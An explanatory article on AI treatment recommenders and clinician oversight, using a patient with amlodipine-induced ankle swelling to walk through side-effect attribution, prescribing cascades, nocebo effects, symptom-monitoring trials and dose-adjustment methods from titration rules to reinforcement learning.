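# AI treatment recommenders, side effects and clinician oversight: adaptation, overrides and automation bias

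## Treatment recommenders and the clinicians who use them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. A treatment recommender is decision support that proposes a treatment, a dose or a change of therapy, which the clinician can accept, change or reject. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces computer-based versions to the 1970s, when they were time-consuming to use, connected poorly with other hospital software and were often limited to academic projects. Many now run inside the electronic health record or the order-entry software clinicians use to prescribe, so the advice can appear while the clinician is still entering the prescription.

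The systems differ in how they produce recommendations. In a rule-based system, people write rules of the form "if this is true of the patient, then show that". A learned system uses a statistical model fitted to past data, and even its makers may struggle to explain in clinical terms why it produced a given recommendation.

### The main forms

The most familiar form is the drug alert, a warning that appears when an order breaks a rule, such as when the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes or the patient has a recorded allergy to it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which of these programs it regulates as medical devices, gives other examples. One program warns that a patient with asthma should not get a non-selective beta-blocker. Another flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. These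 alerts are of limited use for side effects because they are triggered by orders, and a patient can develop a symptom from a drug ordered last month without anyone placing a new order.

Dosing calculators use a formula to calculate a dose. The FDA guidance describes one for people with diabetes, which calculates a mealtime insulin dose from the carbohydrate in the meal, the person's blood glucose before eating and the exercise they expect to do. Patients use that calculator themselves, but clinicians use similar ones for drugs with a narrow safe range.

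Learned treatment recommenders draw on more of the record and choose among treatments. Many of the research systems use reinforcement learning, a method that learns a sequence of decisions by scoring their delayed results. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews this research. The most visible branch of the research concerns intensive care, where several models have learned from old records how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

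Doctors can also type a case into a general language model, the technology behind chatbots, and ask what to do next. These models were not designed around one clinical decision, and they answer in fluent prose, with no fixed list of inputs and no formula to inspect. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, by Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, cites a systematic review that found fragile reasoning, inaccurate diagnoses and, in places, too much caution. The models in that review predate the article, which is from April 2026, so the findings may not hold for the ones doctors use now.

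### A patient with swollen ankles

A recommender might have to propose the next step for a 70-year-old who started amlodipine for high blood pressure two weeks ago and whose ankles have begun to swell.

Amlodipine is a calcium channel blocker, which lowers blood pressure by relaxing the walls of the arteries. Swelling of the lower legs is a common, dose-dependent side effect of this class of drug. *Leg edema with (S)-amlodipine vs conventional amlodipine given in triple therapy* gives reported rates from 5% up to 70% at high doses. The range is wide partly because trials assess swelling differently. *The combination of amlodipine/valsartan 5/160 mg produces less peripheral oedema than amlodipine* reports swelling within eight weeks in 184 of 591 patients (31%) on 10 mg of amlodipine, compared with 39 of 592 (7%) on 5 mg plus valsartan, a blood-pressure drug of another class.

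An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during treatment, whatever its cause, while a side effect is an unwanted effect that the treatment caused. In the same trial, all 184 patients on the higher dose had the adverse event, and their physicians suspected the drug in 171 of them. The physicians could have been wrong either way, since some of the 171 might have swelled without the drug and some of the other 13 might have been reacting to it.

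Two weeks is a little early for swelling caused by amlodipine. *A Retrospective, Observational, EMR-Based Real-World Evidence Study to Assess the Incidence* found swollen feet in 23% of patients on the drug, with a mean onset of 69 ± 50 days. Electronic medical records tend to date a symptom from the visit when someone noted it, so the true onset was probably sooner. Amlodipine is therefore the obvious explanation to consider, though heart failure can also cause swollen ankles in a 70-year-old. The patient's blood pressure still needs treatment, so stopping the tablets would solve at most part of the problem.

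### From the record to the patient and back

A recommender is part of a loop. It takes in patient data and recommends a treatment, and a clinician decides on the treatment. The patient takes it or doesn't, and the outcome becomes new data.

Information can get lost at every step, starting with the patient's record. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to get vaccines to people without a spleen. It relied on the problem list, a summary of the patient's diagnoses, but that list omitted the spleen removal for 71% of the patients whose records mentioned it. Ankle swelling that a nurse types into a free-text note can be missed in the same way. One remedy is to ask patients directly. Dullabh and colleagues describe a texting service at Mercy, a US health system, that prompts chemotherapy patients to report and rate their symptoms and sends the answers to clinicians.

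The recommendation comes from a policy, which is a rule that maps the known facts about a patient to a recommended action. "If the ankles swell on amlodipine, halve the dose" is a crude policy. A learned policy does the same thing but may use hundreds of variables.

An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change a recommendation, or to proceed despite an alert. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, and it can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice. For example, a recommender that uses only the blood-pressure readings, which are still high, might propose doubling the amlodipine, and a doctor might sign the order without asking about the swollen ankles. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. This happens if the swelling comes from heart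 failure and nobody examines the heart because no warning appeared.

Clinicians accept, modify, delay or ignore the software's recommendations, so Zhao treats the software and its user as a single joint policy. The model's accuracy alone is a weak guide to patient outcomes, since clinicians may reliably reject its bad recommendations or miss good ones because they have stopped reading.

Another problem is that hospital data may record what a doctor ordered rather than what the patient received, as Zhao warns, and the difference can be larger at home. *Incidence and risk factors of calcium channel blocker–related edema in hypertensive patients* reports swelling in 38.7% of 292 patients in Ethiopia, nearly all of them on amlodipine, and notes that the swelling may affect whether people keep taking the drug. If the 70-year-old stops taking the tablets without telling the doctor, the next blood-pressure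 reading will be high, and the record will make it look as though amlodipine has failed.

Once someone records the outcome, it can change this patient's next recommendation or the model itself. In patient-level adjustment, the model stays the same but returns a different answer because its input now includes the swollen ankles. This can happen the same afternoon. A model update changes the recommender, and with it the advice that future patients get. It requires results from many patients, since one patient's swollen ankles are weak evidence about the drug. Any mistake in the update affects every later patient. A locked model does not update itself. It gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version.

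Using a recommender changes the data available for updating its model. If every patient stops amlodipine on its advice at the first sign of swelling, later records will contain almost nobody who stayed on the drug, and so almost no evidence of whether the swelling would have settled. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's advice changes the data people later use to judge or retrain it.

### Informing, recommending and acting

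How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what stands between it and the patient. Some software only informs, as with Mercy's symptom reports or a plain notice that two drugs interact. Other software recommends a treatment, but a person still has to order it. A third kind changes the treatment itself, as some insulin pumps do when they adjust the dose from a glucose sensor. This third kind is rare in prescribing, but a pilot in Utah is one example. Zhao similarly divides reinforcement-learning systems into those that generate hypotheses, support a clinician or control a device, and argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible the action is. That seems right, and it means that a study that justifies showing doctors a ranked list may be far too weak to justify removing the doctor.

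US law draws a related distinction by exempting decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Two restrict the data the software may use, and exclude software that analyzes medical images, for example. The other two require that the software support the clinician's judgment without replacing or directing it, and that the clinician be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. The digoxin alert for low potassium can qualify. But FDA classes a program as a device if it estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning from symptoms and blood levels and then indicates the antidote, because it gives a specific directive and the decision is urgent. Urgency matters because a hurried clinician has little time to check the recommendation, and FDA's guidance cites automation bias as part of its reasoning.

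For swollen ankles, a program that gives the doctor a prioritized list of next steps could stay outside device regulation if the doctor can see what the ranking is based on. One program that FDA counts as a device ranks depression treatments from a database of clinical studies but neither gives the doctor the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient. A program that returned a single instruction, such as "stop amlodipine", would be harder to classify. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, but swollen ankles usually have more than one appropriate option.

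The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the advice, but there is reason to doubt that they do. Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of a sample of primary care physicians failed to catch and fix all the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients.

### What is in use in 2026

Drug alerts are routine. Sutton and colleagues already counted them among the most widespread kinds of decision support in 2020, since order-entry software comes with checks on doses, duplicate therapies and interactions. Their adoption figures are too old to rely on; one, from 2013, is that 41% of US hospitals with electronic records had decision support. Sutton and colleagues also found no agreed standard for which interactions should trigger a warning or how prominent it should be, so the same prescription may trigger an alert in one hospital and not in another.

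These systems help patients somewhat. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* describes earlier summaries of the evidence as showing modest gains in adherence to guidelines and modest reductions in illness. Some trials report large improvements in practice, others little or no change, and some found unintended harms. The software can work well on narrow tasks. A hospital in Heidelberg found that one in five substitutions was wrong when it switched inpatients to the drugs it kept in stock, so it built an algorithm to make the switches. Sutton and colleagues report that the algorithm handled 91.6% of 202 cases automatically and made no errors. That is a good result, but about 185 error-free switches are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%.

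Doctors' use of AI tools in general is growing quickly, probably in large part because of language models. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of over 80% also includes the 9% who were uncertain which tools their practice offered. Use for summaries of medical research and standards of care rose the most, from 13% in 2024 to 39%, while use for assistive diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%.

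The survey does not show how many doctors take treatment advice from a language model, because its published results have no category for treatment advice and do not separate language models from other AI. But a doctor who asks for a summary of the standard of care for swelling in a patient on amlodipine is more or less asking for a recommendation, so that 39% probably includes some treatment advice.

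Reinforcement-learning recommenders are still mostly research. Zhao's review is a selective, single-author preprint, so it offers no count of studies, but it describes a literature dominated by policies built and scored on past records. A typical intensive-care paper uses one or two hospital databases to estimate how patients would have fared if clinicians had followed the software, without changing anyone's treatment. Gaps in the records can distort these estimates. The sickest patients get different treatments for reasons that the data only partly capture, so a model can attribute the effects of severe illness to the drug. Studies of phone-based health coaching more often randomize people, which addresses that problem, but they often measure short-term changes in behavior and don't establish whether anyone's health improves.

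## Deciding whether a symptom is a side effect

The record of the 70-year-old on amlodipine now shows the prescription and, two weeks later, swollen ankles, but nothing that connects the two. Either amlodipine or heart failure could explain the swelling, so the symptom is not a usable signal until someone judges how likely it is that the treatment caused it. This judgment, called attribution, has to come before a recommender can respond sensibly. If amlodipine caused the swelling, the patient needs a lower dose or a different drug. If heart failure did, the patient needs tests and probably more treatment, and stopping amlodipine would let blood pressure rise without reducing the swelling.

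### The evidence for and against the drug

Timing is mostly useful for ruling a drug out. If a patient's ankles were swollen before the first tablet of amlodipine, the drug didn't start the problem. Swelling that begins afterwards is weaker evidence that the drug is the cause, because 70-year-olds get swollen ankles for many reasons, and some will happen to get them in the weeks after a new prescription.

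Amlodipine widens the small arteries more than the veins, so pressure builds up in the capillaries between them and fluid leaks into the tissue around the ankles. The swelling should therefore affect both legs and get worse at higher doses. Swelling in only one leg would fit a blood clot better. The doctor also has to consider other causes, including heart, kidney and liver disease and the patient's other drugs. *Reducing prescribing cascades* notes that gabapentin and pregabalin, when taken for chronic pain, also cause swelling in up to about 10% of patients.

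The remaining evidence comes from changing the treatment. If the swelling improves after the patient stops the drug, and especially if it returns after the patient restarts the drug, there is much stronger evidence that the drug caused it. Clinicians routinely restart some drugs, such as statins, but doing so after a dangerous reaction would be reckless.

The Naranjo scale turns this evidence into a score. The assessor answers ten questions with "yes", "no" or "do not know". The first five cover the evidence above, and *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* lists them with their points.

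| Question | Yes | No | The patient at two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive reports of this reaction already exist? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not tried) |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could another cause have produced it alone? | −1 | +2 | 0 (not known) |

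The other questions cover matters such as the drug's level in the blood and objective confirmation of the event, which earns one point once a doctor has seen the swelling. That brings this patient's total to 4. On the usual cut-offs, 1 to 4 points means a drug reaction is possible, 5 to 8 probable, and 9 or more definite. An examination that ruled out other causes would raise the score to 6, improvement after stopping the drug would then raise it to 7, and a relapse after restarting would raise it to 9. The patient can therefore reach "probable" while still taking the drug, but reaching "definite" would require the swelling to return after a restart.

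The scale assesses one drug at a time and ignores interactions, which makes it a poor fit for older patients on several drugs. It also performs poorly for some organs. *Vaccine-Related Autoimmune Hepatitis* reports a sensitivity of 54% and a negative predictive value of 29% for drug-induced liver injury when the scale is compared with one made for the liver. This means it misses nearly half the cases, and about seven in ten of the patients it rules out have the injury.

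Assessors also disagree. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool*, seven investigators used the Naranjo scale on the same 40 cases. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rated 3% of their assessments "definite", but 45% when they scored the same cases with the new Liverpool tool. If software stored "probable" or "definite" as a measured probability, the value would partly reflect which questionnaire was used. The Naranjo scale is more defensible as a checklist, and *Assessing causality by means of the Naranjo scale in a paediatric patient* makes roughly that case for it.

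### From a score to a probability

Anyone who knows the relevant rates can calculate a probability directly. The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from a study.

Suppose that 10% of patients on amlodipine develop swollen ankles, compared with 2% of similar patients who don't take it. Of 1,000 patients on the drug, 100 get swollen ankles, and 20 of those would have had them anyway. The drug accounts for the other 80:

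(10% − 2%) / 10% = 80%

Now suppose that all 100 stop the drug, and that the swelling clears in 90% of the drug-caused cases and 30% of the others. It clears in 72 of the 80 and in 6 of the 20. Of the 78 patients who recover, 72 had a side effect:

72 / (72 + 6) ≈ 92%

The other 22 patients still have swollen ankles, and amlodipine caused the swelling in only 8 of them (36%). Persistent swelling is therefore more informative than recovery, which only makes amlodipine, already the likely cause, somewhat likelier.

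The answer depends heavily on the background rate. If 5% of similar patients get swollen ankles without the drug, the drug explains only half of the cases, and recovery after stopping raises that to 75%. This second calculation may fit a patient with known heart disease better. The background rate is also hard to get from ordinary records. *Incidence and risk factors of calcium channel blocker–related edema in hypertensive patients*, the Ethiopian study, enrolled only people on this class of drug, so it can't show how many would have had swollen ankles without it. Even when records include untreated patients, those patients may differ from the treated ones in age or illness, and then subtracting their rate gives the wrong answer.

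### When the swelling looks like a new disease

In a prescribing cascade, a drug causes a side effect and the clinician adds a second drug instead of reducing or stopping the first, often because the side effect looks like a new disease. When amlodipine causes swollen legs, the second drug is often a loop diuretic, which makes the kidneys pass more water and salt. A recommender can make the same mistake. A rule that maps swollen legs to a diuretic will do so unless it also checks the medication list, and a learned policy can reproduce the mistake from doctors' decisions in its training data.

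Vouri, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced*, looked for this cascade in US insurance claims from 1.2 million people who started amlodipine or a closely related drug. If the drug did not lead to diuretic prescriptions, about as many patients should start a loop diuretic before it as after it. Among patients without heart failure, 19,210 started one in the 360 days before and 36,608 in the 360 days after, a ratio of 1.87 after adjustment for prescribing trends. Most of the excess came in the first four months. The ratio was higher at high doses (2.20) than at low doses (1.61), as one would expect from a dose-dependent side effect. The excess amounts to about 1.4% of everyone who started the drug.

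Doctors also add diuretics when high blood pressure gets worse, which explains some of the excess. Vouri and colleagues ran the same analysis on ACE inhibitors and ARBs, blood-pressure drugs that aren't associated with this swelling, and still found a ratio of 1.27, so 1.4% looks somewhat high. But they also excluded anyone with a heart failure diagnosis up to 360 days after the first prescription, so they would have missed cascades in which doctors mistook the swelling for heart failure, which are probably the more harmful ones.

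A diuretic may not relieve swelling caused by amlodipine, because the fluid has leaked out of the capillaries and the patient may not have too much fluid overall. *Amlodipine and frusemide* cites studies suggesting that diuretics do little for this swelling, and warns of dehydration, disturbed blood salts and low blood pressure, with a risk of falls in older patients. Reducing or stopping amlodipine usually helps. Before a recommender proposes a new drug for a new symptom, it should therefore check whether the patient has recently started, or increased, a drug that can cause that symptom.

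Pharmacists can do the same check by phone. In *Pharmacy-led interventions to reverse and prevent prescribing cascades in primary care*, they reached 37 patients who had just started an ACE inhibitor or a drug in the same class as amlodipine. Six reported a cough or swelling that could have started a prescribing cascade, and the calls led to a change of treatment for two of them. Few calls changed treatment, though text messages would cost much less.

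### Side effects that never reach the data

All of this assumes that somebody reported the symptom. *Population‐level evidence of survival benefits of patient‐reported outcome symptom monitoring software systems* (Basch, Charlot and Dueck, 2020) cites numerous studies in which care teams missed up to half of patients' symptoms. One reason is that patients may think a symptom is normal in their situation, according to the oncologist Ethan Basch in Healio's *Electronic symptom reporting reduces ED visits, improves quality of life* (2025). For example, a 70-year-old could easily assume that swollen ankles are normal at that age.

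Other symptoms reach the clinic but not the recommender, because a nurse records them only in free text and the recommender uses only coded fields.

Patients who stop a drug because of a side effect may also disappear from the data. Suppose that 50 of the 100 patients with swollen ankles in the illustrative example stop taking the tablets and don't come back. The data then contain 50 cases among 950 patients, a rate of 5.3% instead of 10%. The share of cases that the drug appears to cause falls from 80% to 62%, so amlodipine looks safer because some of the people it harmed are missing from the data. These missing outcomes cause further problems when developers retrain the model.

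### Symptoms from taking a tablet

Nocebo effects distort the data in the opposite direction. A nocebo effect is a symptom that arises because the patient expects a treatment to cause harm, and it can make a drug appear to cause symptoms that a placebo would also have produced.

The SAMSON trial compared people's symptoms with and without statins, which lower cholesterol. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment*, recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting them. Each participant received twelve one-month bottles in random order. Four contained atorvastatin 20 mg, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app, without knowing which tablets they were taking.

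The mean score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The difference between statin and placebo was well within what chance could produce. Howard and colleagues divide the rise on placebo by the rise on the statin to get what they call the nocebo ratio:

(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

About 90% of the extra symptoms on the statin also appeared on placebo. Symptoms were bad enough that participants stopped taking the pills early in 17.2% of placebo months, compared with 21.6% of statin months.

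The SAMSON results on stopping tablets make attribution harder to automate. Symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when participants stopped the statin, and on 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo. In the amlodipine example, recovery raised the probability that the drug had caused the swelling, because recovery was three times as likely if it had. In SAMSON, the extent of relief did not distinguish statin from placebo, so relief should barely change the probability. Howard and colleagues also warn that people tend to stop tablets when they feel worst and restart them when they feel well. A symptom that comes and goes by itself will then seem to depend on the tablets.

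Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again. A recommender that treated their original symptoms as proof of a side effect would have steered them away from a drug that half of them turned out to tolerate.

But SAMSON doesn't show that statins never cause symptoms. It tested one statin at one dose, and it excluded people whose symptoms were slow to appear or who had dangerous reactions such as rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle. Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate a ratio for each participant, but the results were erratic, so they used a group average, 0.9, instead. An average can hide a few people with a genuine reaction. One participant withdrew after extreme symptoms that began immediately in the second and third statin months, but not in the first.

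HCPLive's *do n of 1 studies prove statin muscle complaints are bogus* argues that n-of-1 trials cannot discredit statin muscle symptoms unless they recruit the right patients. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* describes StatinWISE, which recruited 200 patients with muscle symptoms and also found little difference between statin and placebo. Dose may matter more than patient selection. In the blinded STOMP trial, summarized in *Statin intolerance and statin-associated muscular pain*, 9.4% of people on 80 mg of atorvastatin had muscle pain, compared with 4.6% on placebo. By the formula used for amlodipine, the drug would account for about half of those cases.

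Nocebo effects are probably a smaller worry with swollen ankles, which a doctor can see and measure. They matter more for fatigue, aches and nausea, where the patient's report is often the only evidence.

### Asking patients every week

One remedy for under-reporting is to ask patients about their symptoms, and several randomized trials in cancer care have tested this. In *Symptom monitoring with patient-reported outcomes during routine cancer treatment*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2015) had chemotherapy patients at a New York cancer center report 12 common symptoms by computer, and compared them with patients under usual care. Nurses received an email when a symptom was severe or getting worse. *Remote Oncology Care* reports that, among the 766 patients, quality of life improved in 34% of those monitored and 18% of those under usual care. Fewer monitored patients visited an emergency department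 (34% versus 41%), and their median survival was longer (31.2 versus 26.0 months).

The software in this trial flagged symptoms, and the nurses had to decide how to respond. *Electronic Systems for Patients to Report and Manage Side Effects* notes that clinicians received no specific guidance for doing so. Nurses still acted on 77% of the alerts, according to Medical News Today, with phone advice, supportive medication, chemotherapy dose changes and referrals.

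A larger trial did not reproduce the five-month survival benefit. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results of PRO-TECT, which randomized 52 oncology practices and enrolled 1,191 patients with metastatic cancer. Survival was nearly identical in the two groups (hazard ratio 0.99, 95% CI 0.83 to 1.17), but monitoring had other, more modest benefits. Monitored patients averaged 1.02 emergency visits in the first year, compared with 1.30 under usual care, and their physical function took a median of 12.6 months to deteriorate, compared with 8.5. Patients completed 91.5% of the weekly surveys, which suggests that even very ill people will report their symptoms regularly when asked.

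*Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Karsten, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what happens after an alert. This German trial analyzed 909 women and asked staff to phone patients within 48 hours of each alert. The monitored group's 24,180 follow-up reports triggered 3,019 alerts, and 2,559 of those led to contact with the patient. Of these contacts, 48.5% required no intervention, and a phone consultation resolved another 44.2%. The first change of cancer treatment came no sooner in the monitored group.

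Staff made many phone calls about problems that needed no action, although a call can reassure a patient, and staff couldn't have known beforehand which ones to skip. Fatigue at six months was 5.4 points lower with monitoring, on a scale where 3.3 points counts as a meaningful difference. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the monitored women reported less fatigue at the start and more of the comparison group dropped out.

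In all three trials, the alerts depended on how severe a symptom was or how much it had worsened, regardless of its cause. Fatigue from chemotherapy and fatigue from the cancer could both prompt a call from a nurse. Patients seem to have benefited without anyone formally identifying the cause, so alerting someone who can act on a symptom is probably worthwhile even when the software can't determine what caused it.

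There is much less evidence for software that also chooses how to respond to a side effect. UCLA Health's *Artificial intelligence may soon help doctors treat patients with ovarian cancer* announced a 200-patient trial of one such system. For a patient with nerve damage from chemotherapy, it might suggest a lower dose, nutritional supplements or acupuncture, and the doctor and patient would decide whether to follow the suggestion. The announcement includes only favorable feedback from a pilot, with no results on whether the system reduces side effects.

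### Acting before the cause is certain

A doctor needs enough confidence about a symptom's cause to choose among the available responses, but rarely needs certainty. A wrong guess has worse consequences with some responses than with others.

The easiest first step is to ask the patient. For the 70-year-old, the useful questions are when the swelling began, whether it affects both legs, whether the patient is breathless and which tablets the patient actually takes. If the answers are missing, a recommender should return these questions before it proposes a drug. Tests come next when another explanation would be serious. Here they would include a heart examination and simple blood and urine tests.

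Reducing the amlodipine dose treats the most likely cause of the swelling and tests it, because swelling from amlodipine should ease at a lower dose. The blood pressure may rise, so the patient needs another reading soon. Stopping the drug is a clearer test but leaves the blood pressure untreated, and suddenly stopping some other drugs, such as beta-blockers, is dangerous.

Switching replaces the suspected drug while keeping the blood pressure under treatment, but the new drug can cause the same problem. One patient in the pharmacists' study moved from amlodipine to barnidipine, a drug of the same class, still had swollen ankles, and then moved to losartan with spironolactone. Choosing the alternative and its dose is a separate calculation. Referral makes sense when the tests point to a disease that the prescriber doesn't usually treat, or when the symptom persists after the drug has cleared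 the body.

Swelling of the face or throat with difficulty breathing, a blistering rash, jaundice, and severe muscle pain with dark urine all need urgent care, even before anyone works out whether a drug caused them. The patient should usually stop the suspect drug at once, even if it is only a possible cause, because missing a few days of most drugs does far less harm than taking another dose during a severe reaction. The drug must not be restarted to confirm the diagnosis.

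Swollen ankles alone can usually wait a few days, but swelling with breathlessness or chest pain, or a single painful, swollen calf, needs assessment the same day. If a recommender estimates an 80% probability that a symptom is a side effect, that estimate still leaves a 20% chance of other causes, including heart failure and blood clots.

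## Adjusting treatment for one patient

Suppose the doctor examines the 70-year-old, finds no sign of heart failure and concludes that amlodipine is probably causing the swollen ankles. The doctor then has to decide what to change. Patient-level adjustment methods use the swelling and the latest blood pressure to produce a new prescription, without changing the model. They range from a simple rule to software that plans a whole course of treatment. Most of the trial evidence concerns insulin, probably because a blood glucose test shows within hours how well a dose has worked.

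### Fixed titration rules

Titration means changing a dose in steps according to the patient's response. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared their software with standard titration rules. One rule, for patients whose only insulin is long-acting, uses the glucose reading before breakfast.

| Glucose before breakfast (mg/dL) | Change in dose (units) |
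|---|---|
| Below 80 | −2 |
| 80 to 109 | 0 |
| 110 to 139 | +2 |
| 140 to 179 | +4 |
| 180 or more | +6 |

A patient who takes 20 units and has a reading of 150 moves to 24 units. If the next reading is 75, the dose drops to 22. The rule doesn't use the patient's weight, kidney function or diet, but it tends to reach a suitable dose over several days because each reading corrects the previous step. It is also easy to check, because a nurse who sees a jump from 20 units to 40 knows that something has gone wrong.

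The rule fails when a reading has an unusual cause. If glucose is high because the patient missed last night's injection, the rule still adds 4 units, and the larger dose may then push glucose dangerously low. Low glucose is the main side effect of insulin. The first row of the table addresses it, but subtracts the same 2 units whether the reading is 75 or 40. Another rule, for patients who also inject insulin at meals, cuts the long-acting dose by 20% when glucose falls below 70.

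A rule for amlodipine would need at least two inputs, blood pressure and swelling. Whoever writes it would have to decide in advance what to do when they conflict, as in the 70-year-old, who needs more amlodipine to lower blood pressure but less to reduce ankle swelling.

Hospitals already use rule-based software for insulin. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, GlucoTab, which kept mean glucose at 151 mg/dL in a pilot study with no comparison group.

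### Fitting a dose to one patient

A fixed rule assumes that two more units of insulin do roughly the same thing in everyone. The alternative is to measure how this patient responds. CURATE.AI, a dosing platform, fits a curve to a single patient's past doses and measured responses, typically a parabola:

response = b₀ + b₁ × dose + b₂ × dose²

The curve has three unknown numbers, so the patient must have tried at least three doses. As an illustration, suppose that the 70-year-old's systolic blood pressure was 160 without amlodipine, 148 on 5 mg and 142 on 10 mg. The curve through those points is

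blood pressure = 160 − 3 × dose + 0.12 × dose²

The curve predicts a blood pressure of about 153 on 2.5 mg, so halving a 5 mg dose to relieve the swelling would raise it by about 5 points. A second curve could relate the dose to the swelling.

With so few readings, a single odd one can change the advice. Blood pressure easily varies by 5 points between visits. If the reading on 5 mg had been 143 instead of 148, the curve would turn upward at about 8 mg, and the software would calculate that the last 2 mg raise blood pressure. Repeated readings at each dose would help, but they take weeks, and the patient's condition may change in the meantime.

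Walter's *AI helps HIV patients avoid adverse side effects* describes a trial of Parabolic Response Surface, a platform that uses the same idea. Ten men with HIV but no symptoms took a standard combination of three drugs. The researchers varied only the dose of tenofovir, the one of the three most often associated with serious side effects, trying 150, 200 and 300 mg. Across 144 weeks of data, cutting the dose from 300 to 200 mg did not affect the men's outcomes.

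Cutting the dose of the most troublesome drug by a third would be worthwhile. But even if treatment failed in none of the ten men, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%. Walter also doesn't report how many side effects occurred, so his account is better evidence that the lower dose still worked than that it prevented any side effects.

### Planning several decisions ahead

Treatment often takes several decisions, and an early one can limit the later ones. A dynamic treatment regime is a series of rules, one for each decision, that map the patient's history so far to the next treatment. For high blood pressure, the first rule might start amlodipine at 5 mg. The second might raise the dose if blood pressure is still high and the ankles are normal, or add valsartan if they are swollen. The rules have to be chosen together, because a slightly weaker first drug may be the better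 choice if it leaves safer options for the second decision.

Reinforcement learning is a way to find such rules from data. It describes a treatment problem with four terms. The table shows what each term means in RL-DITR, the insulin system that Wang and colleagues built.

| Term | Meaning | In RL-DITR |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the software knows about the patient at a decision | A summary of past glucose readings, symptoms, diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results |
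| Action | The treatment it can choose | An insulin dose from 1 to 40 units |
| Reward | A score for what happens next | A number from −1 to 1, calculated from glucose |
| Policy | The rule that maps a state to an action | A neural network that proposes the dose |

The aim is a policy that earns the highest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. RL-DITR divides the day into seven periods and multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each period of delay, so a good reading a day from now counts a little under half as much as one now.

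The choice of reward has clinical consequences. RL-DITR scores every glucose reading below 70 mg/dL as −1, so a reading of 65, which a glass of juice can fix, counts the same as a reading of 30, which can cause a seizure. Very high glucose can also score −1. Zhao warns that a policy can exploit whatever a reward omits and still be mathematically optimal.

Q-learning is one common method for finding a policy. It estimates a value Q(s, a), which is the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step in the data, it corrects the estimate:

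Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward that followed, *s′* is the patient's next state, and the maximum is the value of the best action *a′* available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error each update corrects.

Suppose the software's Q estimate for halving the amlodipine dose is 6 for patients with swollen ankles. In one patient, the swelling eases and blood pressure rises slightly, for a reward of 2, and the best action in the new state has a value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the value based on this step is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 6 to 6.5, to 6.05. Once the estimates settle, the policy recommends the action with the highest Q in each state.

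### Penalties, limits and exclusions

If the reward counts only benefits, the software doesn't count side effects against a treatment. One solution is to subtract a penalty for expected harm. Another is to set a maximum risk and choose the most beneficial treatment within it. The two methods can lead to different choices, as in this invented example.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 | 4 |
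| Risk of severe harm | 1% | 0.1% |
| Score with a harm weight of 500 | 10 − 500 × 0.01 = 5 | 4 − 500 × 0.001 = 3.5 |
| Within a risk limit of 0.5%? | No | Yes |

The penalty leads to option A, while the limit leads to option B. With a harm weight of 500, one severe harm cancels out the benefit to fifty patients on option A. The penalty would also lead to B if the weight were above about 667, but few doctors could say whether they mean 500 or 700. They could more easily say whether a 1% risk is acceptable.

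A penalty also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any risk. With a harm weight of 1,000, B scores 3 and A scores 0. But if A's benefit rose from 10 to 14, A would score 4 and win again. Under the 0.5% limit, A is excluded however large its benefit. That is reassuring for a blood-pressure drug, but less so for a patient with a fatal cancer, who may reasonably accept a 1% risk for a good chance of remission. A limit also requires a fairly exact estimate of a small risk. Showing that a risk is below 0.5% takes roughly 600 treated patients with no severe harm.

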